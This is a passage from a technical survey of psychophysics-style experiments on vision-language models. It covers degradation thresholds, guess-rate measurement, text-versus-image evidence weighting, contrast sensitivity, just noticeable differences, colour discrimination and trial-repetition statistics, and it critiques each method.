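*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* records a medical model's answer at all 15 steps of its noise and blur scales instead of stopping at the first failure, so it can detect recoveries. Of the three models tested, only MedGemma gave enough confident, correct answers on clean images to follow. Some of its answers recovered after failing, and others alternated between failure and recovery. The study sets the threshold for a whole collection of images at the point where the share of confident, correct answers first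 falls to the score a model would get by always naming the most common diagnosis. It describes this point as a first crossing because accuracy may later rise above that score again. At the threshold, MedGemma still gave a definite answer in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage, even though the prompt allowed it to decline.

### Answers that never change

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, about half of the answers on RePOPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture, stayed the same through all eight levels. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but 93.3% of the unchanged answers were right. Averaged over the twelve benchmarks, overall accuracy fell by 12 to 28 points, while the accuracy of the unchanged answers stayed within about three points of overall accuracy on the clean images.

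Blur cannot lower the accuracy of answers that never change, because each is right or wrong on the blurred image just as it was on the clean one. The 93.3% figure shows that these stable answers were about as accurate as the others to begin with, and that the correct ones still earn credit on the benchmark when the image is unreadable.

On yes/no questions, a model could produce most of this pattern by answering "no" whenever it cannot detect the object. Blur would then change every original "yes" to "no" and leave every original "no" unchanged. With roughly equal numbers of each, about half of the answers would never change, most of those would be right, and overall accuracy would fall to near 50%. Zhou and colleagues compare their results with a model that picks "yes" or "no" with equal probability at each blur level, which would match its original answer at all seven degraded levels less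 than 1% of the time. A model with a fixed default answer would match about half the time, so their comparison makes stable answers look more remarkable than they are.

LLaVA lost the least accuracy and kept the most answers under blur, but the scores without any image suggest an explanation other than greater robustness to blur. These figures pool all 42,078 questions, and the last column uses the visual gain from the first section (clean accuracy minus accuracy with no image).

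| Model | Clean | Strongest blur | No image | Share of visual gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.0% | 37.2% | 34.8% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.1% | 34.1% | 37.8% | 112% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.7% | 34.8% | 34.2% | 97% |

At the strongest blur, all three models had lost nearly all the accuracy they gained from seeing the picture. LLaVA's accuracy fell less because the picture had improved it less. The 7B Qwen model did worse with an unreadable picture than with no picture.

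Zhou and colleagues also covered the images with grey squares, hiding 25%, 50% and then 75% of an 8-by-8 grid. Squares hidden at one level stayed hidden at the next, so each step only removed information. Between 48% and 65% of answers stayed the same throughout. Some of those answers may be well founded, since a quarter of the picture can be enough to recognise a street or a kitchen.

When an image is too degraded to help, models often fall back on what is usually true. The 7B Qwen model was asked what some cows were eating, and the correct answer was grain. It kept answering "hay" as the blur increased, and its explanations shifted from what the picture showed to what cows generally eat.

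Models do the same with sharp pictures. Zhou and colleagues used 197 pairs of normal and edited images, where the edit changed a familiar count, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. The 3B model counted correctly in 138 of the normal images but in only 6 of the edited ones. When a model gave the familiar number for an edited image, a small classifier trained on its internal activations could often still recover the true count partway through the network (in 50% of cases for the 3B model and 62% for the 7B). A model can therefore give an unchanged answer even when it has encoded the detail that changed.

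### Blurring only the part that matters

Whole-image blur cannot show which part of the picture an answer depends on. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the region that the question asks about. Software picked out the main noun in the question, found the object and traced its outline, and a blur 20 pixels wide then covered that area. For each question, Zhang compared the probabilities that the model gave to possible next words before and after the blur:

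VSI = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is a word's probability with the clean image, and q is its probability when the region is blurred. The visual sensitivity index (VSI) is zero if nothing changes. If the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 78% and that of "no" rises from 10% to 22%, the index is 0.05, which Zhang uses as the cutoff for questions whose answer probabilities hardly change.

Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of questions fell below that cutoff. In a sample of 200 questions given to Qwen3-VL-8B, 41.5% fell below it when the blur covered the region, but only 6% when it covered the whole image. So the models do respond to the image, but often not to the object in question. This is sometimes reasonable, since a large bus is still recognisable after a 20-pixel blur, and a place setting suggests a fork even when the fork is unrecognisable.

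The questions that degradation hardly affected tended to be the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between pairs of models. A threshold therefore depends on the questions as well as the model. Two tests with the same blur scale can give different thresholds because one has more questions that models can answer from the surroundings.

Zhang argues that the visual information reaches the model but goes unused. On 83 low-sensitivity questions, a simple classifier could tell blurred from clean images 72–79% of the time using the output of each model's vision encoder, while the models' answers changed on only 2–11% of the questions. The difference between those figures is hard to interpret because guessing would get the classifier to 50%, and detecting blur is not in itself a reason to change an answer.

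Low sensitivity does not reliably predict errors. On POPE, the yes/no test that RePOPE corrects, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of questions wrong and none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, which tests basic visual distinctions, it got 15% of the least sensitive fifth wrong and 25% of the most sensitive fifth. These percentages match 2 errors in 19, 3 in 20 and 5 in 20, so the groups were probably tiny and the reversal on MMVP could easily be chance. Across all six models, the least sensitive fifth had about 1.7 times as many errors as the most sensitive fifth on POPE and about the same number on MMVP.

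The index worked best on science questions with Qwen2.5-VL-32B. When one wrong and one right answer were picked at random, the wrong one had the lower sensitivity 87% of the time, though this figure is based on only 46 questions. The figure was 29% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on mathematics. Its wrong answers tended to be more sensitive than its right ones, so a stable answer alone is not a sign of failure.

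### Removing image tokens

A VLM's vision encoder turns a picture into a list of vectors, called image tokens, which the language model processes alongside the question. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) deleted some of these tokens at random. Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3% of their accuracy on POPE when 75% of the tokens were removed. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 3 12B did slightly better with 25% removed than with none removed, and their accuracy did not fall steadily as more were removed.

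Deleting tokens after encoding makes the models look more robust than they are. The encoder has already mixed information between parts of the picture, so the remaining tokens can carry traces of the deleted ones, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. When they blacked out 75% of the picture itself, accuracy fell from 95% to 77% for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 94% to 76% for LLaVA. A threshold measured as a share of tokens removed is therefore not comparable with one measured as a share of the picture covered.

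They also blacked out only the pixels of the object in the question. Seven models still said the object was present in 67–94% of cases on POPE, compared with 93–99% for the intact pictures. Many of these answers are defensible, because a black patch in the shape of a baseball glove is still good evidence of a glove. Replacing the object with an unrelated one is a stricter test. Six models still said "yes" in 27–63% of those cases, apparently because they relied on the rest of the scene.

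Even when the answer stayed the same, the gap between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" usually narrowed. An experimenter with access to those probabilities can detect the effect of damage before the answer flips.

### Measuring the guess rate

Setting the guess rate g to one over the number of options assumes that a model guesses at random when it has no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by removing the images from six benchmarks without telling the models. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

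Those figures are ratios, so they are not themselves guess rates. The counts that Asadi and colleagues give for GPT-5.1 allow a direct comparison:

| Benchmark | One over the number of options | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% |

Using the wrong floor g shifts the estimated threshold. On MMMU-Pro, assuming g = 0.25 puts the midpoint at 50.5% accuracy, halfway between 25% and 76%, whereas the measured g puts it at 62%. At 50.5%, the model is less than three points above the measured floor and has already lost about 91% of the accuracy it gained from the image. For a curve with s = 8, this error makes the threshold about 18 units too high.

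Models can score well on questions about images without seeing the images, because the questions and answer options contain clues. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On a held-out test, it beat the leading VLMs and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average.

The problem is larger on some benchmarks than on others. In tests by Lan and colleagues, seven models scored 50–57% on POPE with no image, close to the 50% expected from guessing on yes/no questions. They scored 38–51% on A-OKVQA, where guessing would give about 25% because questions normally have four options. Since g also differs between models, it needs to be measured for each model on the questions in the test.

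The prompt also affects the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. In a perturbation test, the model isn't told that the picture is useless, so it shouldn't be told this in the blank trials either.

Results also depend on the kind of blank used. When Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an option, Qwen3-VL-32B never chose it when given no image, but chose it 81% of the time when noise made up three quarters of the picture. A plain grey or black image of the usual size, with the usual prompt, keeps the rest of the test unchanged. It is sensible to run trials with no image too, and to report both scores if they differ.

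An alternative to measuring g is to remove the questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues dropped every question that any of three models got right this way, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. But this also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck, whereas measuring g keeps them in the test. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of questions (1 − 0.75³), even if every question required the image.

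### When text competes with the image

In practice, an image often comes with a caption, a document or search results. If that text suggests an answer, it changes how far the image can be degraded before the image no longer determines the model's answer.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four open VLMs 2,765 questions in which a passage supported one answer and the picture another. They blurred the picture at six levels and replaced words in the passage at six levels, from none to all, making 36 combinations. They counted neither answer as correct and measured only which source the model followed.

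They describe the outcome with a sum:

preference for the text's answer = prior + β_T × text evidence + β_V × image evidence

Each term is in log-odds, where zero means no preference and 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. The prior is the model's preference between the two answers when given only the question. The researchers measured the evidence from each source by showing the model that source without the other. Image evidence is negative because it favours the picture's answer. An observer who treats the two sources as independent and follows Bayes' rule would give both a weight of 1 (β_T = β_V = 1). A biased observer gives one source more weight than the other.

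An invented example shows how this moves the crossover. Suppose there is no prior preference, both weights are 1, and the image's evidence shrinks with blur as follows:

| Blur width in pixels | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of image evidence | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A clear passage with a strength of 3 ties with the image at a blur of 4, and beyond that the model follows the text. If scrambled words cut the passage's strength to 1.5, the tie moves to a blur of 8, even though the image and the model's visual ability are unchanged. A model that gives text half the weight of images would also reach the tie at 8 with the clear passage.

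To test the formula, Barua and colleagues fitted the two weights using combinations in which at most one source was damaged, then predicted preferences on new questions with both damaged. The formula explained 80–86% of the variance for three models and 69% for Gemma 3. A rule that follows the source with higher confidence explained 45–61%. Without refitting, the weights worked nearly as well when the researchers blacked out parts of the picture and made the passages less relevant.

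A blur of only 2 pixels shifted Qwen3.5-4B's average preference from image to text on scanned documents, probably because it made small print illegible. The shift was more gradual on photographs. With undamaged inputs, text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as image evidence, since a passage can state its answer outright. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V weighted text only 56–68% as heavily as images, but they could still favor the text because its evidence was stronger before weighting.

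In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) used almost the same formula on 2,000 questions about photographs. They estimated the prior with a blank grey image and no document, then subtracted it from the other measurements. They define good behaviour as that of an ideal observer, which gives both sources a weight of 1.

| Model | Image weight | Text weight | Text weight ÷ image weight |
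|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.32 |

No model matched the ideal observer. With equally strong evidence from each source, the two LLaVA models would switch to the text at a milder blur than InternVL3 would.

At a blur of 16 pixels, the four models got 44–50% of answers right from the image alone. With a correct document added, they got 95–97% right, so a test that included the document would find no blur threshold in that range. Adding 20 false documents to the correct one cut accuracy to 20–49% even with a sharp image. The published differences imply that accuracy was only about 5–10% with both the false documents and the blur. False text can reduce a model's accuracy well below what it would be with a useless image alone, so blank-image trials have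 to include the same text as the main test.

A model sometimes follows text over an image because it is biased toward a particular answer. Basavaraj and Chandel tested models on paired items. For instance, one item showed a dog with a document claiming it was a cat, and the other showed a cat with a document claiming it was a dog. In 28–41% of pairs, the model gave the same answer both times, following the text in one case and the image in the other. Testing only the first item of such a pair could lead an experimenter to mistake a bias toward "cat" for a weakness in the model's vision.

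## Detection and discrimination experiments taken from vision science

Vision scientists often test simpler abilities than VLM benchmarks do, such as whether an observer can see a faint pattern or tell two images apart. Several studies have tested VLMs this way, and the thresholds they measure are limits of perception rather than points at which a model fails a benchmark task.

### Contrast sensitivity

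Contrast is how far brightness varies around its average. People need little contrast to see stripes or blobs of medium width, and more to see very broad or very fine ones. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues measured how the contrast needed depends on width in eight open VLMs with 2 to 8 billion parameters (*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2025; published in *Neural Networks* in 2026).

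Each image was a grey square, 256 pixels wide, containing random noise. The researchers filtered the noise into patches of roughly one size, which they describe by spatial frequency (the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the viewer's field of vision). At each frequency they used 160 contrasts, evenly spaced from 0 (plain grey) to 0.8. They asked in 25 different wordings whether the image contained a pattern, and showed ten images for each combination of wording, frequency and contrast.

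They then fitted a Weibull curve to the share of "yes" answers at each contrast c:

P(yes) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β)

Here α sets the curve's position and β its steepness. The threshold, α(ln 2)^(1/β), is the contrast at which the model outputs "yes" half the time. Sensitivity is one divided by the threshold, so a model with a threshold of 0.02 has a sensitivity of 50. An earlier short paper from the same group, *Contrast Sensitivity Function of Multimodal Vision-Language Models* (2025), used logistic curves instead.

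The table compares each model's sensitivity curve, averaged over the 25 wordings, with a standard human curve. The correlation measures how similar the curves are in shape, and the error measures the typical gap in sensitivity.

| Model | Correlation with human curve | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.86 | 131.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.84 | 131.6 |
| Magma-8B | 0.76 | 131.2 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.69 | 125.2 |
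| InternVL3-2B | 0.59 | 125.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.54 | 109.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.37 | 126.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.31 | 130.6 |

The two models whose curves are shaped most like the human curve also have the largest errors. Four of the errors lie within one point of each other and are about what a model that detected nothing would score, probably because those four models are so much less sensitive than people that the error is close to the height of the human curve.

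The correlations depend on an assumed viewing distance, because a model has no viewing distance of its own. The researchers set 64 pixels to one degree of visual angle, as on a modern display. Human sensitivity peaks at 4 to 6 cycles per degree, which at this scale means patterns that repeat every 11 to 16 pixels. At 32 pixels per degree, the peak would fall on patterns half that width, and every correlation in the table could change even though the models stayed the same.

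### Wording and response bias

Ten of the 25 wordings replaced the word "pattern" with a noun such as "texture" or "motif", ten added a word such as "visible" or "evident", and five changed the word order. The InternVL2.5 models' answers varied a good deal with the wording, and LLaVA-1.5's varied less.

A change of wording might alter how well a model detects the noise, or only how readily it answers "yes". The fitted curve cannot distinguish these effects because it assumes that the model never answers "yes" to a plain grey square. Suppose that a model's evidence for a pattern grows by one standard deviation for every 0.05 of contrast, whatever the wording, and that the wording affects only how much evidence is required for a "yes" answer.

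| Evidence needed for "yes" | "Yes" to plain grey | Contrast at 50% "yes" | Reported sensitivity | Contrast at d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.10 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.05 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.025 | 40 | 0.05 |

The reported sensitivity varies fourfold across the rows, although the model's vision is identical in each. The last column gives d′, the bias-free measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory, which is the same in every row.

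Suppose a more cautious wording only makes a model less ready to say "yes", and evidence grows with contrast in the same way at every frequency. The wording would then multiply all the thresholds by the same factor. The sensitivity curve would get lower but keep its shape, so its correlation with the human curve would stay the same. In the short paper, which tested four models, that correlation varied between wordings, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.40 for BLIP2-7B. A simple shift in readiness to say "yes" therefore cannot explain the whole effect of wording.

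That does not prove that wording changes what the models detect, because some of the nouns change the question. Random noise arguably has no "motif" or "design", so a model that clearly detects it could still correctly answer "no", while "yes" is the more natural answer to "Is there a noise on the image?" The five changes of word order keep the meaning the same and would give a cleaner test if the researchers reported them separately.

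The short paper's figures should also be read with caution. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average curve had a correlation of 0.85 with the human curve, but its 25 separate curves had an average correlation of −0.24. The error was 97.6 for the average curve and a mean of 45.7 for the separate curves. An average curve cannot be further from the human curve than the separate curves are on average, so the two calculations must differ in some other way, such as the scale or the method of averaging. That difference may also explain the change of sign in the correlation.

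Comparing "yes" rates for plain grey images would show how much of the effect is bias. The experiment included these images as its zero-contrast condition, but they are all identical. With random sampling switched off, a model would give the same answer to every one, so d′ could not be calculated. An experimenter could instead use the probabilities of "yes" and "no", or the forced-choice design described earlier, in which the model picks which of two squares has the pattern.

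False alarms can also depend on the object in the picture. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) varied how much of an object was coloured and asked VLMs whether to describe it as coloured. VLMs sometimes described completely uncoloured objects as coloured if the real object has a typical colour, as an apple does, but they did not do this with plain shapes. A colour threshold measured with pictures of fruit would therefore come out too low, and subtracting the false-alarm rate for plain shapes would not correct it.

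### Contrast sensitivity as a predictor of accuracy

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also tested whether these curves predict which kinds of image damage impair a model most. They used Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten easy categories. In one test, they filtered out part of the detail at a single spatial frequency, and in the other, they added noise at that frequency. They call this noise adversarial, although it is random rather than computed to mislead a particular model. The overall change in pixel values was the same at every frequency.

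InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B both lost the most accuracy when the damage was at the frequencies to which they were most sensitive. The more sensitive model also lost more accuracy, and noise reduced accuracy more than filtering did.

This is weak evidence that a model's contrast sensitivity predicts which perturbations harm its performance most. The two models belong to one family, and the researchers chose them because their sensitivity peaks at medium frequencies. Those frequencies may carry most of the information about what an object is, in which case perturbing them would harm any model's performance most, whatever its contrast sensitivity. A better test would use models whose sensitivity peaks at different frequencies and check whether the most harmful frequency shifts with the peak. The link between higher sensitivity and larger losses is still a good reason not to treat a low detection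 threshold as a sign of robustness.

### Just noticeable differences

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, measured the smallest change that 20 VLMs report when they see two versions of an image side by side. Their dataset has 21,598 original images and about 489,000 altered ones. The 12 types of change are:

- blur, noise, JPEG compression, banding (visible steps in smooth shading), and changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation
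- a mask over part of the image, a QR-code watermark and a text watermark
- a change in the camera's angle or distance

Most distortion types have 50 levels, while JPEG compression and banding have 100. The model compares the original image with level 1, then level 2, and so on, and answers each time whether there is a noticeable difference. The JND is the level that starts the first run of three "yes" answers. The model must also explain each answer. If a separate language model finds that the explanation contradicts the answer, the trial counts as no difference noticed. To find further JNDs, the search restarts with the image at the first JND as the reference.

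The table gives average JNDs for a selection of changes and models:

| Change | People | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.9 | over 50 |
| Noise | 2.2 | 8.7 | 7.8 | 12.8 | 50.0 |
| Brightness | 8.9 | 19.7 | 20.3 | 32.6 | over 50 |
| Contrast | 3.4 | 15.6 | 15.0 | 29.4 | over 50 |
| Text watermark | 1.7 | 20.4 | 25.2 | 29.6 | over 50 |
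| Camera angle | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 5.5 | over 50 |
| JPEG compression (of 100) | 52.7 | 44.4 | 41.3 | 97.2 | over 100 |

The best models are nearly as good as people at detecting blur and changes in camera angle, and they detect JPEG compression at lower levels than people do. They are much worse than people at detecting watermarks. The human figures come from 12 people who reported when an image began to flicker. That is a different task from comparing two still pictures, so part of the gap may come from the method.

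DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny failed to detect nine of the 12 changes at any level. These results are censored, like the noise thresholds beyond the tested range in the benchmarks above, and it isn't clear that poor vision caused them. For several small models, including the DeepSeek-VL2 family, Chen and colleagues rejected over 80% of responses, mostly because the explanation was missing. If 80% of explanations fail at random, a model that detects every change has only a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of giving three valid answers in a row, so its JND would usually fall beyond the tested range.

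A bias toward "yes" has the opposite effect. The search never shows two identical images, so it cannot measure false alarms. A model that answered "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability would need 14 trials on average to give three "yes" answers in a row, which would put its JND at about level 12. If its explanations passed the check, it would beat all 20 models on brightness, contrast, text watermarks and JPEG compression.

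This also makes the effect of the prompt harder to interpret. Four models reported smaller changes when the question named the type of change, with JNDs falling by 38% for blur and 68% for banding. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models otherwise attend to what the image means and overlook small distortions. But asking about blur may also suggest that there is some. Testing the models on pairs of identical images would show how often the suggestion alone produces a "yes".

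#### Changes below the JND

A model may detect two changes together that it misses separately. Chen and colleagues combined a brightness change and a contrast change, each at a fifth of its average JND, on about 100 images where the model had been slow to detect either. Qwen2.5-VL-72B detected none of the combinations, but Gemini 1.5 Pro detected 57%. Gemini detected only 2% of the combinations of brightness and colour saturation, so a general bias towards answering "yes" is unlikely to explain the 57%. Thresholds for separate perturbations may therefore be a poor guide to performance on images with several perturbations.

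A model's answers can also change because of damage that it does not report. Chen and colleagues compressed the images in a general question-answering test to about each model's own JPEG threshold:

| Model | JPEG quality | Question types with changed answers (of 14) | Largest share changed in one type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57 | 0 | 0% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 55 | 14 | 25% |
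| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 16 | 4 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3 | 12 | 33% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash detected compression before it changed any of their answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B usually reported no difference until the quality was almost as low as it can go, by which point a third of its answers about celebrities had changed. Its JND for compression is therefore above the level at which its answers start to change. The table lists changed answers rather than errors, so some changes may have been corrections.

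#### Sharpness and noise

Jenkin, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Psychovisual Experimentation Using mLLMs as Observers*, measured JNDs for sharpness and noise in Gemini 2.0 Flash, using pairs from a set of photographs that Kodak made for judging image quality. The JND was proportional to the image's relative quality. Human JNDs often follow a similar rule, Weber's law, in which the smallest noticeable change is a fixed fraction of the starting level. If that fraction were 10%, an observer would need a change of 2 units from a level of 20, but 5 units from a level of 50. Under such a rule, a JND means little without the level at which it was measured.

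Gemini's judgments of individual pairs were also probabilistic, with more uncertainty about sharpness than about noise. A single pair can therefore have its own psychometric function, as it does for a person. So one "yes" or "no" per pair is not enough to locate the JND. The next section covers how repeatable these judgments are.

### Colour

A VLM receives colours as numbers, so it could in principle detect a difference of a single unit in one colour channel. *Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* used more than 68,000 trials to test whether Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B do this. The models had to find the odd colour out, say whether two colours were the same, or match colours within a group of three.

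The study compared how well several measures of the distance between two colours predict whether a model can tell them apart. The best predictor was ΔE00, a formula that colour scientists designed so that equal distances look about equally different to people. It predicted better than every measure based on pixel values. ΔE00 accounted for the models' sensitivity on its own when only hue and saturation varied, but the models deviated from it systematically when lightness varied too.

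The agreement across tasks makes response bias an unlikely explanation. A model that often answers "same" will do badly on same-or-different questions, but that bias can't determine its answer when it must pick the odd one out. However, the result concerns only relative difficulty, so a model could do worst on the same pairs as people and still need much larger differences overall.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the human-like scale appears after the first step, where the model turns patches of pixels into vectors. At that first step, raw pixel values explained 97% of the variation and ΔE00 only 46%. The study attributes the later human-like structure to training on data that people produced.

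A model with human-like colour distances may still perform better on some colours than others. In *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy at detecting small shifts in hue fell almost to zero for magenta. *VLM's Eye Examination* (2024) found that two early models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, were most sensitive to differences from red and least sensitive to those from green. A threshold measured around one reference colour may therefore not apply to another.

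### Naming the type and severity of damage

Noticing that two images differ is easier than saying what is wrong with one of them. *DistortBench* tests whether a model can identify both the type and severity of damage in a single image. Its 13,500 questions cover 27 types of damage at five severity levels. The best of 18 models, Qwen3.5 27B, got 61.9% right. Three people with experience in imaging averaged 60.2% on a sample of 256 images. When at least two of them agreed, their shared answer was right 65.7% of the time.

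People were better at naming the type of perturbation (84%) than its severity level (70%), and models more often chose a level that was too mild than one that was too severe. Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy in four of five comparisons, by 2 to 8 points. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose steadily with severity, from 38% at the mildest level to 73% at the most severe, while Qwen3.5 27B's dipped at the middle levels.

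The scores at the mildest level are hard to interpret as evidence of perception. The mildest Gaussian blur has a width of 0.1 pixels. At that width, a neighbouring pixel gets e^(−50) of the weight of the central one, so an ordinary image does not change. No observer could see this blur, but a model could still choose the right answer because the image looks clean and one of the options is "very mild".

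The answer options also give away more than the benchmark's stated chance level of 25% allows for. One wrong option has the right type and the wrong level, another has the wrong type and the right level, and the last has both wrong. For example, the options might be:

- Gaussian blur, level 1
- lens blur, level 3
- Gaussian blur, level 3
- JPEG compression, level 5

Only "Gaussian blur, level 3" shares its type with one option and its level with another, so it must be the answer. If the wrong options are otherwise random, this trick gives the right answer about 86% of the time without the image. The models' much lower scores suggest that they rarely use it fully, but even partial use would inflate their accuracy. Running the benchmark without images would measure both this effect and the guess rates in the previous section.

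### Answers that cluster on a few values

Detection studies assume that an observer's responses change gradually as the stimulus gets stronger. Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, found a task where this hardly happens with VLMs. They showed the models two flat, polka-dotted surfaces that meet at a fold and asked for the slant in degrees. The only clue is how the dots shrink and stretch. People underestimate the slant, reporting about 56% of the true value for regular dots, but their answers rise smoothly as the slant increases.

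The VLMs mostly gave the same few numbers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave exactly 0° in 274 of 400 answers, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave −45° in 301 (negative numbers mean the fold points away from the viewer). The true slants ranged from 10° to 75° in magnitude, so 0° was never right. Across 12 recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the true slant explained at most 16% of the variation in the answers, and 4% on average. The models were close to chance even at identifying which way the surface folded.

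Neither more detailed prompts nor labelled examples helped. When the same Qwen model was run on different software, it still gave one number disproportionately often, but the number changed.

Information about slant reaches the language model. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear formula to the image tokens that three of the models pass to their language component, and it explained 83% to 89% of the variation in slant on new images. Training a small Qwen model on 2,000 labelled examples cut its average error from 48° to 5° and raised the number of different answers it gave from 3 to 171, though they still clustered. A threshold based on a model's answers therefore reflects the limit of the whole system, and the vision encoder alone may do much better.

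Clustered responses can make a fitted curve misleading. Suppose an experimenter records how often the reported slant exceeds some cut-off and defines the threshold as the true slant at which this happens half the time. The table compares an observer who reports 56% of the true slant with a hypothetical model that outputs 0° for slants below 40° and outputs 45° for steeper ones.

| Cut-off | Threshold of graded observer | Threshold of clustered model |
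|---|---|---|
| 14° | 25° | 40° |
| 28° | 50° | 40° |
| 42° | 75° | 40° |

The clustered model has the same threshold for every cut-off, and its curve is as steep as possible. The threshold only marks where the model's answers switch between the two numbers it gives most often. The model cannot distinguish 45° from 70°, so the steep curve is not evidence of precise slant perception.

Most of the tested models were worse than this, because their answers barely depended on the slant. The true curve is then flat and has no threshold, but fitting software will usually report one. Suppose a model answers "yes" about 60% of the time at every strength from 0 to 50. If chance makes the fitted logistic curve rise from 58% to 62% over that range, it crosses 50% at a strength of −97. If chance makes it fall from 62% to 58%, it crosses at 147. The experimenter can avoid reporting such a number by checking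 that the curve fits the answers clearly better than a horizontal line does, and that the threshold lies within the range of strengths tested.

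## Repeated-trial and trial-sequence experiments

Measuring a psychometric function requires something to vary by chance from trial to trial. A person's attention varies on its own, but with a VLM, the experimenter largely decides what varies. That decision affects how many trials it takes to estimate a threshold and what that threshold describes.

### Where the chance comes from

One source of randomness is how a VLM generates its answer. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The temperature setting controls how it chooses among them. At temperature 1 it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one.

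Results also vary with the choice of image and with the seed, the number that fixes the exact pattern of random noise added to an image. Repeating one noisy image at temperature 1 measures how much the model's answers vary for that image. Changing the seed measures how the model handles the same photograph under different noise patterns of a given strength. A model's threshold usually refers to how it handles the whole collection of images, which can only be measured by testing different images.

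When a model's output hardly varies, repeating an image adds almost no information. Suppose an experimenter shows 20 images five times each. The within-image correlation, ρ, is 1 if a model's answers to the same image are always equally right or wrong, and 0 if they vary as much as its answers to different images. The number of independent trials that would give the same precision is

effective trials = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

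where N is the total number of trials and m is the number of repeats per image. With ρ = 0.9, the 100 trials are worth 100/4.6, or about 22. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is 10.5 percentage points instead of 4.9. Showing each image once would have been worth 20 trials, so the other 80 calls added the equivalent of two. Even unlimited repeats could not raise the total above 20/0.9, or 22.2. A hundred different images would be worth the full 100.

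Setting the temperature to zero removes the variation between repeats, but not the uncertainty about the collection. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes a warning from the researcher Miller that temperature zero may only turn variation between repeats into variation between questions, which averaging repeats cannot reduce. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance of those chances is 1/12. At temperature zero, every chance above a half becomes 1 and the rest become 0, so the variance rises to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 whether or not the temperature is zero, so temperature zero is worse only for someone who planned to average repeats.

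Temperature can also change the accuracy itself. In an example that *GYROval* cites, expected accuracy rises from 2/3 at temperature 1 to 3/4 at temperature 0. A reported threshold should therefore include the temperature used to measure it.

### How often repeated judgments change

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often six VLMs gave different answers when a comparison was repeated. The researchers used ten scenes, each processed in seven ways to fit its brightness range onto a screen, which gave 210 pairs of pictures. For each pair, the model chose the picture with more contrast, the more colourful one and the better one overall. The researchers ran every comparison three times, in separate calls at temperature 1.

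| Model | Contrast | Colourfulness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.5% | 2.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 6.0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.4% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 8.3% |
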